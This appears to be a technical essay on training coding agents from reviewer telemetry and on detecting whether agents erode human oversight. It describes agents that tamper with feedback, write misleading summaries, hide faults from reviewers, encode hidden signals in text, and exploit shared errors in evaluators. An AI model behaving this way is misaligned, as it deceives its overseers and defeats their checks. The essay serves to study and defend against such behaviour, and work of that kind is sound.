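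Telemetry is also far more plentiful than explicit ratings, since every patch an engineer reviews leaves a reading time and a decision. This lets training pick up smaller effects and rarer kinds of people. If 2% of a company's supervisors approve anything that comes with a confident summary, a few hundred explicit ratings would include only a handful from them, while telemetry would record all their reviews.

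Some passive signals, however, are harder to influence than a rating. Flattery may win a thumbs-up from an engineer who still deletes two lines because they don't work. Signals such as mouse movements also predict preferences only weakly, so a model learns less from each example, though a large enough log can make up for that. Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent 3% longer on the more misleading programs, so a reward that favoured fast approvals would have counted against those programs. But so small a difference is unlikely to matter much next to a 14-point rise in approval.

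The timing of a signal may matter more than whether the person gave it deliberately. In the booking experiment, the chatbot's false confirmation earned a good rating because the user had not yet tried to travel. An explicit rating collected after the travel date would have counted against the lie, as would a passive record of the user rebooking the same trip. Dwell time, hesitation and keystrokes during a review all come before the engineer has seen the code run in production, so they depend on what the agent has led the engineer to believe. A rollback the following week depends much more on how well the patch works.

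## Choosing how far the signals may enter training

A developer can just record an engineer's pauses, also train on them, or go further and use them as the reward. Each step makes more use of the log, but also gives the agent a stronger incentive to change the people who produced it. The developer should choose separately for each signal, because a pause reveals different things from a bug report filed a month later, and is much easier for an agent to influence.

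### Five levels of use

The table lists the options in order of rising pressure on supervisors.

| Level | Information gained | Influence route left open | Suitable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not record | None | None through telemetry, though explicit ratings can still reward influence | Signals nobody has a use for, such as facial reactions to code |
| Measure oversight only | Whether people still check | Managers may pick releases by the measurement | Dwell time, reflexive approvals |
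| Trigger a second review | Better labels where the original ones look doubtful | Outputs that avoid the trigger | Signals that predict careless labels, even weakly |
| Weight labels or rank samples | How strong a preference is, or which outputs to imitate | Outputs that win quick or frequent approval count for more | Signals that match explicit labels, in occasional training rounds |
| Reward in on-policy training | Reactions to the newest model within hours | Every route | Low-stakes outputs whose faults users notice at once, such as autocomplete |

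Like the A/B tests discussed earlier, measuring oversight can become a mild form of training if a manager keeps whichever version of an agent gets faster reviews. The selection pressure is weak because a company compares only a few versions a month, and it is weaker still if the team uses the measurement only to stop releases, not to choose between versions.

When telemetry triggers a second review, the second reviewer's explicit judgement becomes the label. A misleading pause then wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time but doesn't directly corrupt the training data. The agent could still benefit from avoiding the trigger. For example, if the team rechecks every approval that took less than five seconds, a misleading patch that holds the engineer's attention for twenty seconds won't be rechecked. The team should therefore also recheck some approvals at random, and hide the original decision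 and the agent's summary from the second reviewer.

Weighting is riskier than it looks. An explicit label fixes the direction of each example, but weights can reverse the direction of the total. Suppose engineers approve half of the patches that come with a certain kind of summary, taking two seconds each, and reject the other half after ten seconds. The z/t rule described earlier gives each approval a weight of 0.5 and each rejection 0.1, so an even split becomes a five-to-one majority for approval. If the largest weight is R times the smallest, a kind of output that engineers approve with probability p can come out ahead whenever

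p > 1/(1 + R)

With R = 5, that could happen to patches that engineers approve only 17% of the time. Limiting R to 1.5 raises the figure to 40%. A developer can also ignore times that look suspicious. The ranking method of Kaufmann and colleagues treats a comparison that is alone in its group as an ordinary choice, with no information about strength.

A signal can also be too unreliable for ranking samples. *CharacterFlywheel* describes five user signals that Meta tried to predict, including hearts and written feedback. Meta found only two reliable enough for choosing examples to imitate: whether the user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up.

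### Decoupled approval

A developer who wants to go further needs technical safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most proposals for training models not to manipulate people have had mixed success or require cumbersome evaluations. The methods below are instead meant to remove the reward for influencing people.

Decoupled approval separates the output that affects the supervisor from the output that the supervisor judges. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe the procedure:

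1. The agent picks two actions independently, using the same model and the same situation.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor judges how good the other one would be.
4. Training makes the judged action more or less likely, and ignores the one the agent carried out.

Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug quietly or fix it and send the engineer a reassuring message. An attentive engineer would score the quiet fix 0.7 and the fix with the message 0.6, but the message adds 0.3 to the score of whatever the engineer judges next. In ordinary training, the quiet fix scores 0.7 and the fix with the message scores 0.9, so training favours the message. With decoupled approval, an agent that sends the message half the time adds 0.15 to both scores on average. The quiet fix then scores 0.85 and the fix with the message 0.75, so training favours the quiet fix.

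The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
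| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that an agent disturbs the blocks by accident about 6% of the time. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Filtering with an AI judge, which only partly worked in the experiments with simulated users, has a similar weakness.

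The mathematical guarantee for decoupled approval holds only if tampering raises the approval of every possible action by the same amount. A message that makes the engineer less careful about everything nearly meets this condition, but a persuasive summary raises approval only of the patch it describes. If the engineer judges that patch, training still rewards the summary. Decoupled approval therefore helps much more against lasting complacency than against misleading presentation.

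It also takes away much of telemetry's advantage of needing little extra work from people. Somebody has to judge a patch that nobody will use, as well as review the one the agent delivers, so a team that did this for every patch would double its reviewing. The experiment used about 100 million simulated steps, with a neural network providing the approval, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work with the number of judgements people can supply.

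### Ignoring the path through the supervisor

Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval as a special case of their path-specific objectives, which calculate the reward as if the agent had not affected the supervisor's state. To use them, a developer must estimate what that state would have been. For a team reviewing patches, their three suggestions would work roughly as follows:

- Assume that scrutiny stays where it was before the release.
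- Forecast scrutiny from a known trend, such as the usual loss of attention as reviewers gain experience.
- Estimate what scrutiny would be under a trusted policy, for example by keeping some engineers on an older agent as a control group.

All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts in the recommender simulation. They barely affected accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. The version based on a default policy did slightly better than the others.

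This would be harder outside a simulation. The researchers could read their simulated users' interests directly, but no log records how closely a supervisor checks the work. They note that experiments alone generally can't identify these effects over several steps, so the developer has to make further assumptions. A control group best supports these assumptions, but its members have to work with an older agent. A team might use such a group to correct its rewards once a month rather than to calculate a reward for each patch.

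### Short horizons with foresighted approval

*MONA*, the short-horizon method mentioned earlier, targets influence within a task. A progress note would earn credit if an overseer thought it helpful when the agent sent it, but not because the engineer approved the patch an hour later.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too simple, which made the second step easier. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. In a second experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality before deciding on it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the wording of its summary,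 while MONA did not.

MONA's protection disappeared when the approval depended on results. The researchers scored each loan summary by the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The model being trained learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to that signal. An engineer's final approval is also a result, so a developer who used it to score earlier steps would bring back the problem that MONA is meant to prevent.

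MONA leaves single-step deception unsolved, and it also needs many more judgements because somebody has to assess every step of an hour's work. A developer could train a model to give these judgements. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original experiment's data, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while those trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did what was intended 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated but did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. This leaves open whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, and these runs used at most 3,072 training steps instead of about a million.

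### Limiting the strength of optimisation

Developers can train less hard on a signal they don't fully trust. Meta's ceiling on win rates is a rule of this kind, and so is the common penalty for moving far from the original model. If the penalty has strength β and training runs to completion, the new probability of an output x is proportional to

original probability of x × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is its reward. A smaller β allows stronger optimisation.

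The earlier reviewers accept 95% of correct patches, 20% of patches with noticeable faults and 45% of patches with less noticeable faults. Suppose that on tasks the agent can solve, 70% of its patches start out correct and the rest have noticeable faults. On tasks it can't solve, every patch is faulty, and 10% happen to have less noticeable faults.

| | Before training | Gentle training (β = 0.5) | Strong training (β = 0.1) |
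|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches on solvable tasks | 70% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| Well-hidden faults on unsolvable tasks | 10% | 15% | 58% |

Gentle training gives most of the improvement while spreading hidden faults only a little. This works because the reward for being correct is much larger than the reward for hiding a fault. If a signal rewards both about equally, no setting of β gives such a good trade-off. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward.

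### Waiting for the outcome

Another option is to delay the reward until someone can tell whether the work was good. *RLHS* (2025) proposes this for chatbots that give advice. People, or a language model standing in for them, see a simulated outcome of their decision before they rate the chatbot. A false claim that sounded good at the time should then earn a poor rating.

*MONA* argues against training on hindsight, because an agent rewarded for outcomes may find ways to produce outcomes that look good but that its overseers don't understand. It favors training on foresight and dealing with single-step deception by other means. Hindsight and foresight guard against different failures, and *MONA* doesn't recommend its own method for today's systems. For a current coding agent, persuasive but faulty patches seem the more immediate danger, so delayed outcomes are probably the better training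 signal where the agent can't affect how people find or record defects.

Code survival is the easiest later outcome to log, but it is a poor measure of defects. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked nearly 650,000 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects. Among the lines that were later changed, the median change came about 40 days after the code was merged, so a 30-day check would miss more than half of them. Only 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes. Most of the others added features, improved the code or adapted it to something new, and a reward for survival would penalize the agent for those changes too.

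Code survival can also hide a real difference between people's and agents' work. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found no significant difference in how quickly their lines were replaced or removed, but bug fixes replaced or removed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than people's.

A developer therefore has to identify which changes fixed a fault, and the accuracy of the result depends on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about as well as two people agree with each other. In the researchers' earlier work, one version of the rules counted changes as security work because "auth" appears in "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their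 commits.

If a developer penalised an agent for later fixes and also made it responsible for finding bugs, the agent could raise its reward by leaving its own mistakes alone. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent.

Delay is also a problem when the developer releases new versions often. At one release every five hours, the 30-day outcome of a patch arrives 144 versions later. Such delayed rewards suit slower training, in which the developer gathers a month or more of results before updating the model.

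### Why more signals or hidden logs are not enough

Combining many signals does not by itself make telemetry safe, because the signals can all improve together when the code has not. For example, an engineer who stops reading patches will approve more of them, decide faster, delete fewer lines and send fewer complaints.

Suppose each signal's error has a part that all the signals share, with typical size s, and an independent part with typical size e. The typical error of the average of n signals is then

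√(s² + e²/n)

If s and e are both 1, a single signal has an error of 1.41, four have 1.12 and a hundred have just over 1. Adding signals reduces the independent error but not the shared one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for reward models. Combining them helps if their errors are unbiased, but not if the models all reward the same flaws.

Training can then exploit the shared error. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a model on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four language models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. Looking for disagreement among the evaluators would not have been a reliable warning, because disagreement can't reveal an error they all share (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026). A team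 gains more from adding one measurement that doesn't depend on the reviewer's attention, such as tests the agent can't see, than from adding another kind of telemetry.

Hiding the telemetry from the model doesn't solve the problem either. Training on these signals still shapes the model's behaviour even if it never sees a pause or an approval, as in the earlier example where confident summaries spread because engineers accepted them slightly more often. Hiding the logs does make it harder for an agent to single out careless engineers, but the agent may still recognise them from how they write, much as the models trained on simulated users learned to identify exploitable people during the conversation.

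### A decision for 10,000 patches a month

A hypothetical team's engineers review 10,000 agent patches a month, of which 70% are correct. At the earlier reviewers' usual acceptance rates, they accept 7,250 patches, of which 600 are faulty. The team wants to improve the agent using the engineers' hesitation, their acceptance decisions and whether edits survive for 30 days.

Hesitation triggers second reviews on a trial basis, and the evidence doesn't support giving it more influence. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compared agents' merged pull requests that later needed a fix with those that didn't, and found that review times were nearly identical, though slightly shorter for the ones that needed a fix. A trial is still reasonable because time spent reading might be more informative than the overall length of a review.

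Each month, the team rechecks 300 approvals that were unusually fast for the engineer and the length of the patch, along with 300 accepted patches chosen at random. At 15 minutes each, this takes 150 hours. After three months, each group has 900 patches, and a difference of about 2.6 percentage points between their fault rates would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the fast approvals are no worse than the random ones, the team will keep hesitation only as a measure of oversight. It could then try selecting patches by how many commits they needed before merging. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that, within a given project, patches with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix.

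Acceptance is much more informative. About 92% of the accepted patches are correct, compared with 13% of the rejected ones, so ignoring acceptance would waste a lot of good data. The team uses it to choose examples for the agent to imitate, but not as a reward. An accepted patch becomes an example only if it also passes tests that the agent hasn't seen. If those tests catch half of the faulty patches and pass all the correct ones, the faulty share of the examples falls from 8.3% to 4.3%.

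The team removes the agent's summaries from these examples so that training doesn't directly copy whatever wording won approval. It also trains once a month, so ten rounds of selection take ten months instead of about two days, which gives the team time to notice a change. A team with safety-critical code might also train only on patches that had passed a second review.

The weights of those examples depend partly on whether the code survives. After 30 days, a language model classifies any commits that changed the patch by whether they fixed a fault in it, and engineers check a sample of the results. A patch with a confirmed fault becomes an example of what to avoid. If the code has run in production without a known fault, the patch gets a weight of 1.5. It gets a weight of 1 if nobody has run the code or if somebody changed it for an unrelated reason. The team checks again after 90 days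 because many faults will take longer than a month to appear.

None of the three signals becomes a direct reward in on-policy training. The same team might reasonably make an exception for an autocomplete tool, where a programmer sees each short suggestion at once and loses little by rejecting it. A patch, however, can hide a bug for months, and the engineer who approved it may be the only person who has read it.

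The team also uses the 300 random checks to decide when to stop training on acceptance. The checks should find about 25 faulty patches a month. If the agent started hiding its faults as effectively as in the earlier example, that number would rise to about 51, even though the acceptance rate had improved. The team agrees in advance to stop if that happens. Because second reviewers can also miss a well-hidden fault, the team plants some known faults among the patches.

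## Testing whether a model has changed its supervisors

The hypothetical team's monthly checks would show that more faulty patches were getting through review, but not why. The agent might have become better at hiding faults, or the engineers might have stopped looking for them. To find out which, the team would have to test the engineers as well as the patches.

Telemetry alone can't show whether a model has changed its supervisors. If engineers accept more patches and spend less time reviewing them, the agent may be writing better patches that are quicker to check, or the engineers may have started skimming.

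Supervisors can also become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new interface for checking the work of a web-browsing agent. It helped them find errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

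*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on the wrong figures and 55 on the right ones, and their time on the whole task had almost no correlation with their accuracy. Slower workers did do better once the researchers adjusted for things like age and attitudes to AI, so time was a weak guide to accuracy but still of some use.

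Training on a signal can make it unreliable, even if it was a decent measure before. Suppose engineers catch 80% of faults in reviews longer than five minutes and 55% in shorter ones, so review length is a rough measure of scrutiny. If the developer rewards the agent for long reviews, the agent can earn the reward by writing confusing patches, and a long review no longer indicates the same level of scrutiny. The developer therefore needs a measure of scrutiny that it never uses for training.

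### A baseline and a frozen model

For a month or two before the first training update, the team records how often each engineer catches planted faults and how many accepted patches fail a second review, along with acceptance rates and review times. It breaks these down by type of task and time of day, because an average could hide a later change that affects only some reviews.

A baseline isn't enough by itself, as a study of colonoscopy illustrates. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths during the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The data covered 1,443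 procedures by 19 experienced doctors.

The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they had come to depend on the tool. More of the later patients were men, but doctors found more adenomas in men, so that difference can't explain the fall. Doctors spending less time examining the bowel might explain it, but the study didn't report that time. The study also had no group of doctors who never got the tool, so it is hard to rule out other changes over those months.

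The coding team can avoid this problem by randomly choosing some of its engineers to stay on a frozen version of the agent while the rest get each update. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes a similar practice at companies such as Facebook, which exclude a "holdout" group from all their experimental changes. This lets them measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period. Measuring the combined effect matters for an agent with frequent updates because each update might reduce scrutiny by too little to notice.

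Suppose the engineers who get the updates go from catching 80% of planted faults to 62%, while those on the frozen agent go from 80% to 76%. The second group's four-point fall might come from a deadline or from the general boredom of reviewing. Subtracting it from the first group's 18-point fall gives the best estimate of the updates' effect, a fall of 14 points.

Both groups of engineers need the same review tools and a similar mix of work, or the comparison will also pick up those differences. For example, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which automated review comments were associated with longer average closing times. Engineers also copy one another's habits, so it may be better to assign whole teams to each version of the model, although this leaves fewer independent groups to compare.

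### Planting known faults

Airports have tested people's vigilance in this way for years. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a screener could go a whole career without encountering one, so threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. The system records what share of these weapons each screener catches (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the airport in this study caught 88% on average.

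A coding team can take a correct patch, add one known fault and send it through normal review at a random time. The software must block the patch from being merged whatever the engineer decides, and tell the engineer about the fault after the review. It must also keep the result out of the training data, or training could reward the agent for a bug that an engineer approved.

The team can distinguish a change in the engineers from a change in the agent's presentation by giving both groups identical patches with the same plain summary. Engineers who have become careless will still miss more faults. For another random set of patches, the team can attach a summary written by the agent that each engineer normally uses. If the group with the updated agent does worse only on that set, the new summaries are probably the problem.

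The planted faults have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to judge a sample of 600 projected images, and the screeners rated 34% as unrealistic in some way. They rated 65% of the images of loose items in trays as unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags. In some of the unrealistic images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot the fakes will score well without being any better at finding weapons. A team should therefore copy bugs that its agent has really produced, and check that engineers can't guess which patches it has altered.

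The kind of fault the team plants also matters. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

The pattern was similar for code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. People readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones that passed the available checks, while remaining confident in the result. A test made up of crashes and typing errors would therefore make oversight look much better than it is. The team should include silent mistakes, report results for each type separately and keep the mix constant between tests.

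Planting faults also changes how people search. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding trials that always contained a target raised detection on the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%. But in another, where only one of the two letters ever appeared as a target in the added trials, students got no better at finding the other.

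This suggests planted faults may make engineers more careful, but mainly about the kinds of faults the team plants. The detection rate could then overstate how well they catch other faults. Both groups should get planted faults at the same rate, so that any increase in care is about equal.

The low-prevalence effect can also explain weaker scrutiny. If the agent improves, real faults become rarer, and engineers may miss a larger share of those that remain, even though nothing about the patches discourages checking. Fewer faults may still get through overall. If the share of faulty patches falls from 30% to 10% while engineers go from accepting 20% of them to accepting 45%, the faulty patches that get through fall from 6% of all patches to 4.5%. The team would know that its engineers had changed, but would need the second reviews to find out whether the overall result was worse.

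### How large a change to look for

The number of planted faults a team needs depends on how large a change it wants to detect. Studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, give very different figures for the size of the effect.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

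Training people about AI doesn't necessarily protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Doctors given ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations. The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

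Other studies found little or nothing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of it in the notes of doctors who used a chatbot's reports, and found the notes barely distinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence that professionals don't simply copy what an AI system gives them, though the notes could look alike even if the doctors' thinking had changed.

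Most of these experiments measured whether people followed a particular piece of bad advice, not whether months of good advice had made them less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. It also says that early experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour, but Beck and colleagues found that whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no real difference to how people responded to the next seven. A team can't assume that a figure from this literature applies to its own engineers.

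### How many faults to plant

Suppose engineers on the frozen agent catch a share p₁ of planted faults and the others catch a share p₂, and let p̄ be the average of the two. The number of faults to plant in each group is then approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%, so a test will report a difference one time in twenty when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists.

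For a fall from 80% to 55%, p̄ is 0.675. The numerator is about 3.37 and the denominator is 0.0625, so the team needs about 54 faults per group. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 293 per group, because the denominator is much smaller.

These figures assume that every result is independent, but one careless engineer may miss fault after fault. The usual correction is to multiply n by a design effect:

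design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of faults each engineer sees, and ρ is how similar one engineer's results are to each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Beck and colleagues planned their experiment with a design effect of 1.25. If each engineer sees ten faults and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9.

| Fall in detection | Independent results | Design effect of 1.25 | Design effect of 1.9 |
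|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 55% | 54 per group | 68 | 103 |
| 80% to 70% | 293 per group | 366 | 557 |
| 80% to 74% | 771 per group | 964 | 1,465 |

The last row shows a fall of six points, the same as in the colonoscopy study. If the results were independent, the team with 10,000 patches a month could detect a ten-point fall by planting 586 faults over three months, or in about 2% of its patches. With a design effect of 1.9, it would need to plant faults in closer to 4%.

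Adding engineers helps more than planting more faults per engineer. With five engineers in each group and a ρ of 0.1, each group's results can never provide more information than 5/0.1 = 50 independent results, however many faults the team plants. Comparing each engineer with their own baseline removes stable differences between engineers, but the team then needs to plant a reasonable number of faults during the baseline period too.

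### What a small team can learn

If the share of faults that supervisors catch falls from 80% to 55%, a test with 20 faults per group has only about a 39% chance of detecting the drop. The share would have to fall to about 38% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A small test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the supervisors haven't changed.

A team that can't run a comparison can still set up a simple alarm. Suppose its engineers caught 80% of planted faults at baseline. The team plants ten faults a month and investigates whenever the engineers miss five or more. If nothing has changed, this will happen in about 3% of months. If detection has fallen to 55%, it will happen in about half of them, giving an 87% chance of at least one alarm within three months. A fall to 70% is harder to detect, because it would trigger the alarm in only 15% of months. Even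 if nothing changes, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm over a year, so an alarm justifies a closer look but doesn't prove there is a problem.

Small teams can also learn a lot from individual misses. Dissanayake and colleagues found that, among people who missed silent faults, some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, and some had the evidence but misread it. An engineer who never opened the file probably needs fewer patches to review, while one who misread a test result may need a better display or more training. A team can identify either problem without a large sample, but it needs a frozen group to tell whether the updates caused the misses.

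### Rechecking accepted work with more time

Planted faults measure how well engineers find problems the team already knows about. To find other problems that engineers miss, independent reviewers recheck a random sample of accepted patches from both groups without knowing which version of the agent wrote each patch.

Supervisors should also be tested without an AI-generated review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Developers who started with a ChatGPT review found a median of 50% of the problems, the same as those who started without one, even though the ChatGPT reviews already listed 42% of them on average. Developers given a review mostly looked at the lines it had flagged. They also took longer, averaging 56 minutes rather than 42, though this difference was not statistically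 significant. Current models would flag more of the problems, but reviewers might then look even less at the rest of the code.

Even the unaided developers, who had plenty of time and programs of no more than about 500 lines, found only half of the problems, so the 15 minutes for each second review in the earlier example may be too short for a large patch. The team can estimate how many faults its second reviewers miss by planting faults in their sample too. If the reviewers catch half of the planted faults and find 25 real ones, the sample probably contained about 50 real faults, provided these were about as hard to find as the planted ones.

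Second reviewers can also measure how much the agent's summary misleads people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a way to measure automation bias by counting how often people abandon a correct initial judgement after seeing a system's wrong output. A reviewer could record a verdict on the code, then read the agent's summary and record another. If reviewers reverse more correct rejections after reading the new version's summaries than after reading the frozen version's, training has probably made the summaries more misleading.

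### Finding out whether the change lasts

An engineer who skims the new agent's patches might go back to careful reading as soon as the agent changes, or might keep skimming. Google similarly wanted to know whether seeing bad adverts makes people less likely to click on later ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, first checked that two groups of users behaved alike, then showed them different adverts for a long period, often about three months. Afterwards, they showed both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference had to come from the adverts people had seen earlier.

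Largely because of these differences, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper that reports this, found that users' behaviour changed because of the quality of the adverts they had already seen. Engineers' trust may likewise depend on the quality of earlier patches, in which case some of it would be justified.

The coding team could run an equivalent test by having both groups review the same patches at the end of the trial. Airport researchers have used similar tests. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, 124 certified screeners examined 128 images of bags. Half contained a prohibited item, and none of these items came from the airport's own training system. The coding team might use 40 patches that neither version of the agent wrote, half of them faulty. It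 could repeat the test with different patches a month after everyone has moved to the same version. If the engineers who had used the updated agent still did worse, its effect on them would have lasted after they stopped using it.

People usually try harder when they know they are being tested, so a common test set mostly measures engineers' ability. Planted faults show how well they usually work. An engineer who does well on the test but misses planted faults has probably stopped using a skill they still have, which should be easier to fix than losing the skill. The team should therefore keep planting faults after the trial ends.

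Google also got results before a trial ended. Each day, it showed the new version to a different random set of people who normally saw the old one, for that day only. It then compared them with the people who always saw the new version to see how the regular users were changing. A team could similarly switch a few engineers from the frozen group to the new agent each day. With only 40 engineers, the results would be noisy, and the switched engineers might be unusually careful because the agent was unfamiliar.

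### When to stop an update

The team should write its stopping rules before it sees any results, because a rising acceptance rate will make it tempting to explain away a bad one. Three patterns justify stopping:

- Approval rises while the detection of planted faults falls, compared with the frozen group. If the second reviews show that fewer faults are getting through overall, the cause may be that real faults have become rarer. The team should still pause until it has those reviews, since engineers who check less will also miss more if the agent later gets worse.
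- The gains come mostly from a few reviewers or from the hours when people are tired. A better patch should win more approvals at ten in the morning as well as at six in the evening. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed linked their own lapses to rushing and tiredness, although *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. The team should compare similar tasks, because the agent may have improved at the kind of work that those reviewers handle. It should also expect about two of 40 engineers to stand out by chance in tests at the 5% level.
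- The reward rises while independent measures of quality, such as second reviews and hidden tests, do not. Version 12 of Meta's chatbot showed a similar split. A flat result over one month may just reflect a small sample, but a flat result over several months of rising reward suggests that training is improving something other than the code.

A team that tests for a difference every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the monthly results are independent. It can limit the disruption from false alarms by making its first response easy to reverse. When one of the patterns appears, the team holds back the update, stops training on the signal involved and plants extra faults for a few weeks. If the pattern persists, the team returns everyone to the last version that passed and gives them the common test set. Restoring the old model may not restore the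 engineers' old habits, so the team resumes training only when they are again catching about as many faults as they did at the baseline.

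## Consent, privacy and law when supervisors are recorded

A company has to record people at work to train on telemetry or test for its effects. Meta tried this with its own employees in 2026 and stopped within about two months, mostly because of how it had collected and stored the data.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and to take occasional snapshots of their screens. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) used internal memos to describe the plan, which Meta called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that when an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied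 that there was no opt-out on a company laptop.

Meta's stated purpose was to collect examples of people using computers. An internal announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), explained that AI models still struggled with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Training on such examples is imitation, one of the four uses of telemetry. Meta didn't say it wanted to learn from how employees judge an agent's work.

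That distinction might not have lasted. In his memo, Bosworth looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees "direct, review and help them improve". If employees spend their days reviewing agents' work, software that records their computer use will also record how they review it.

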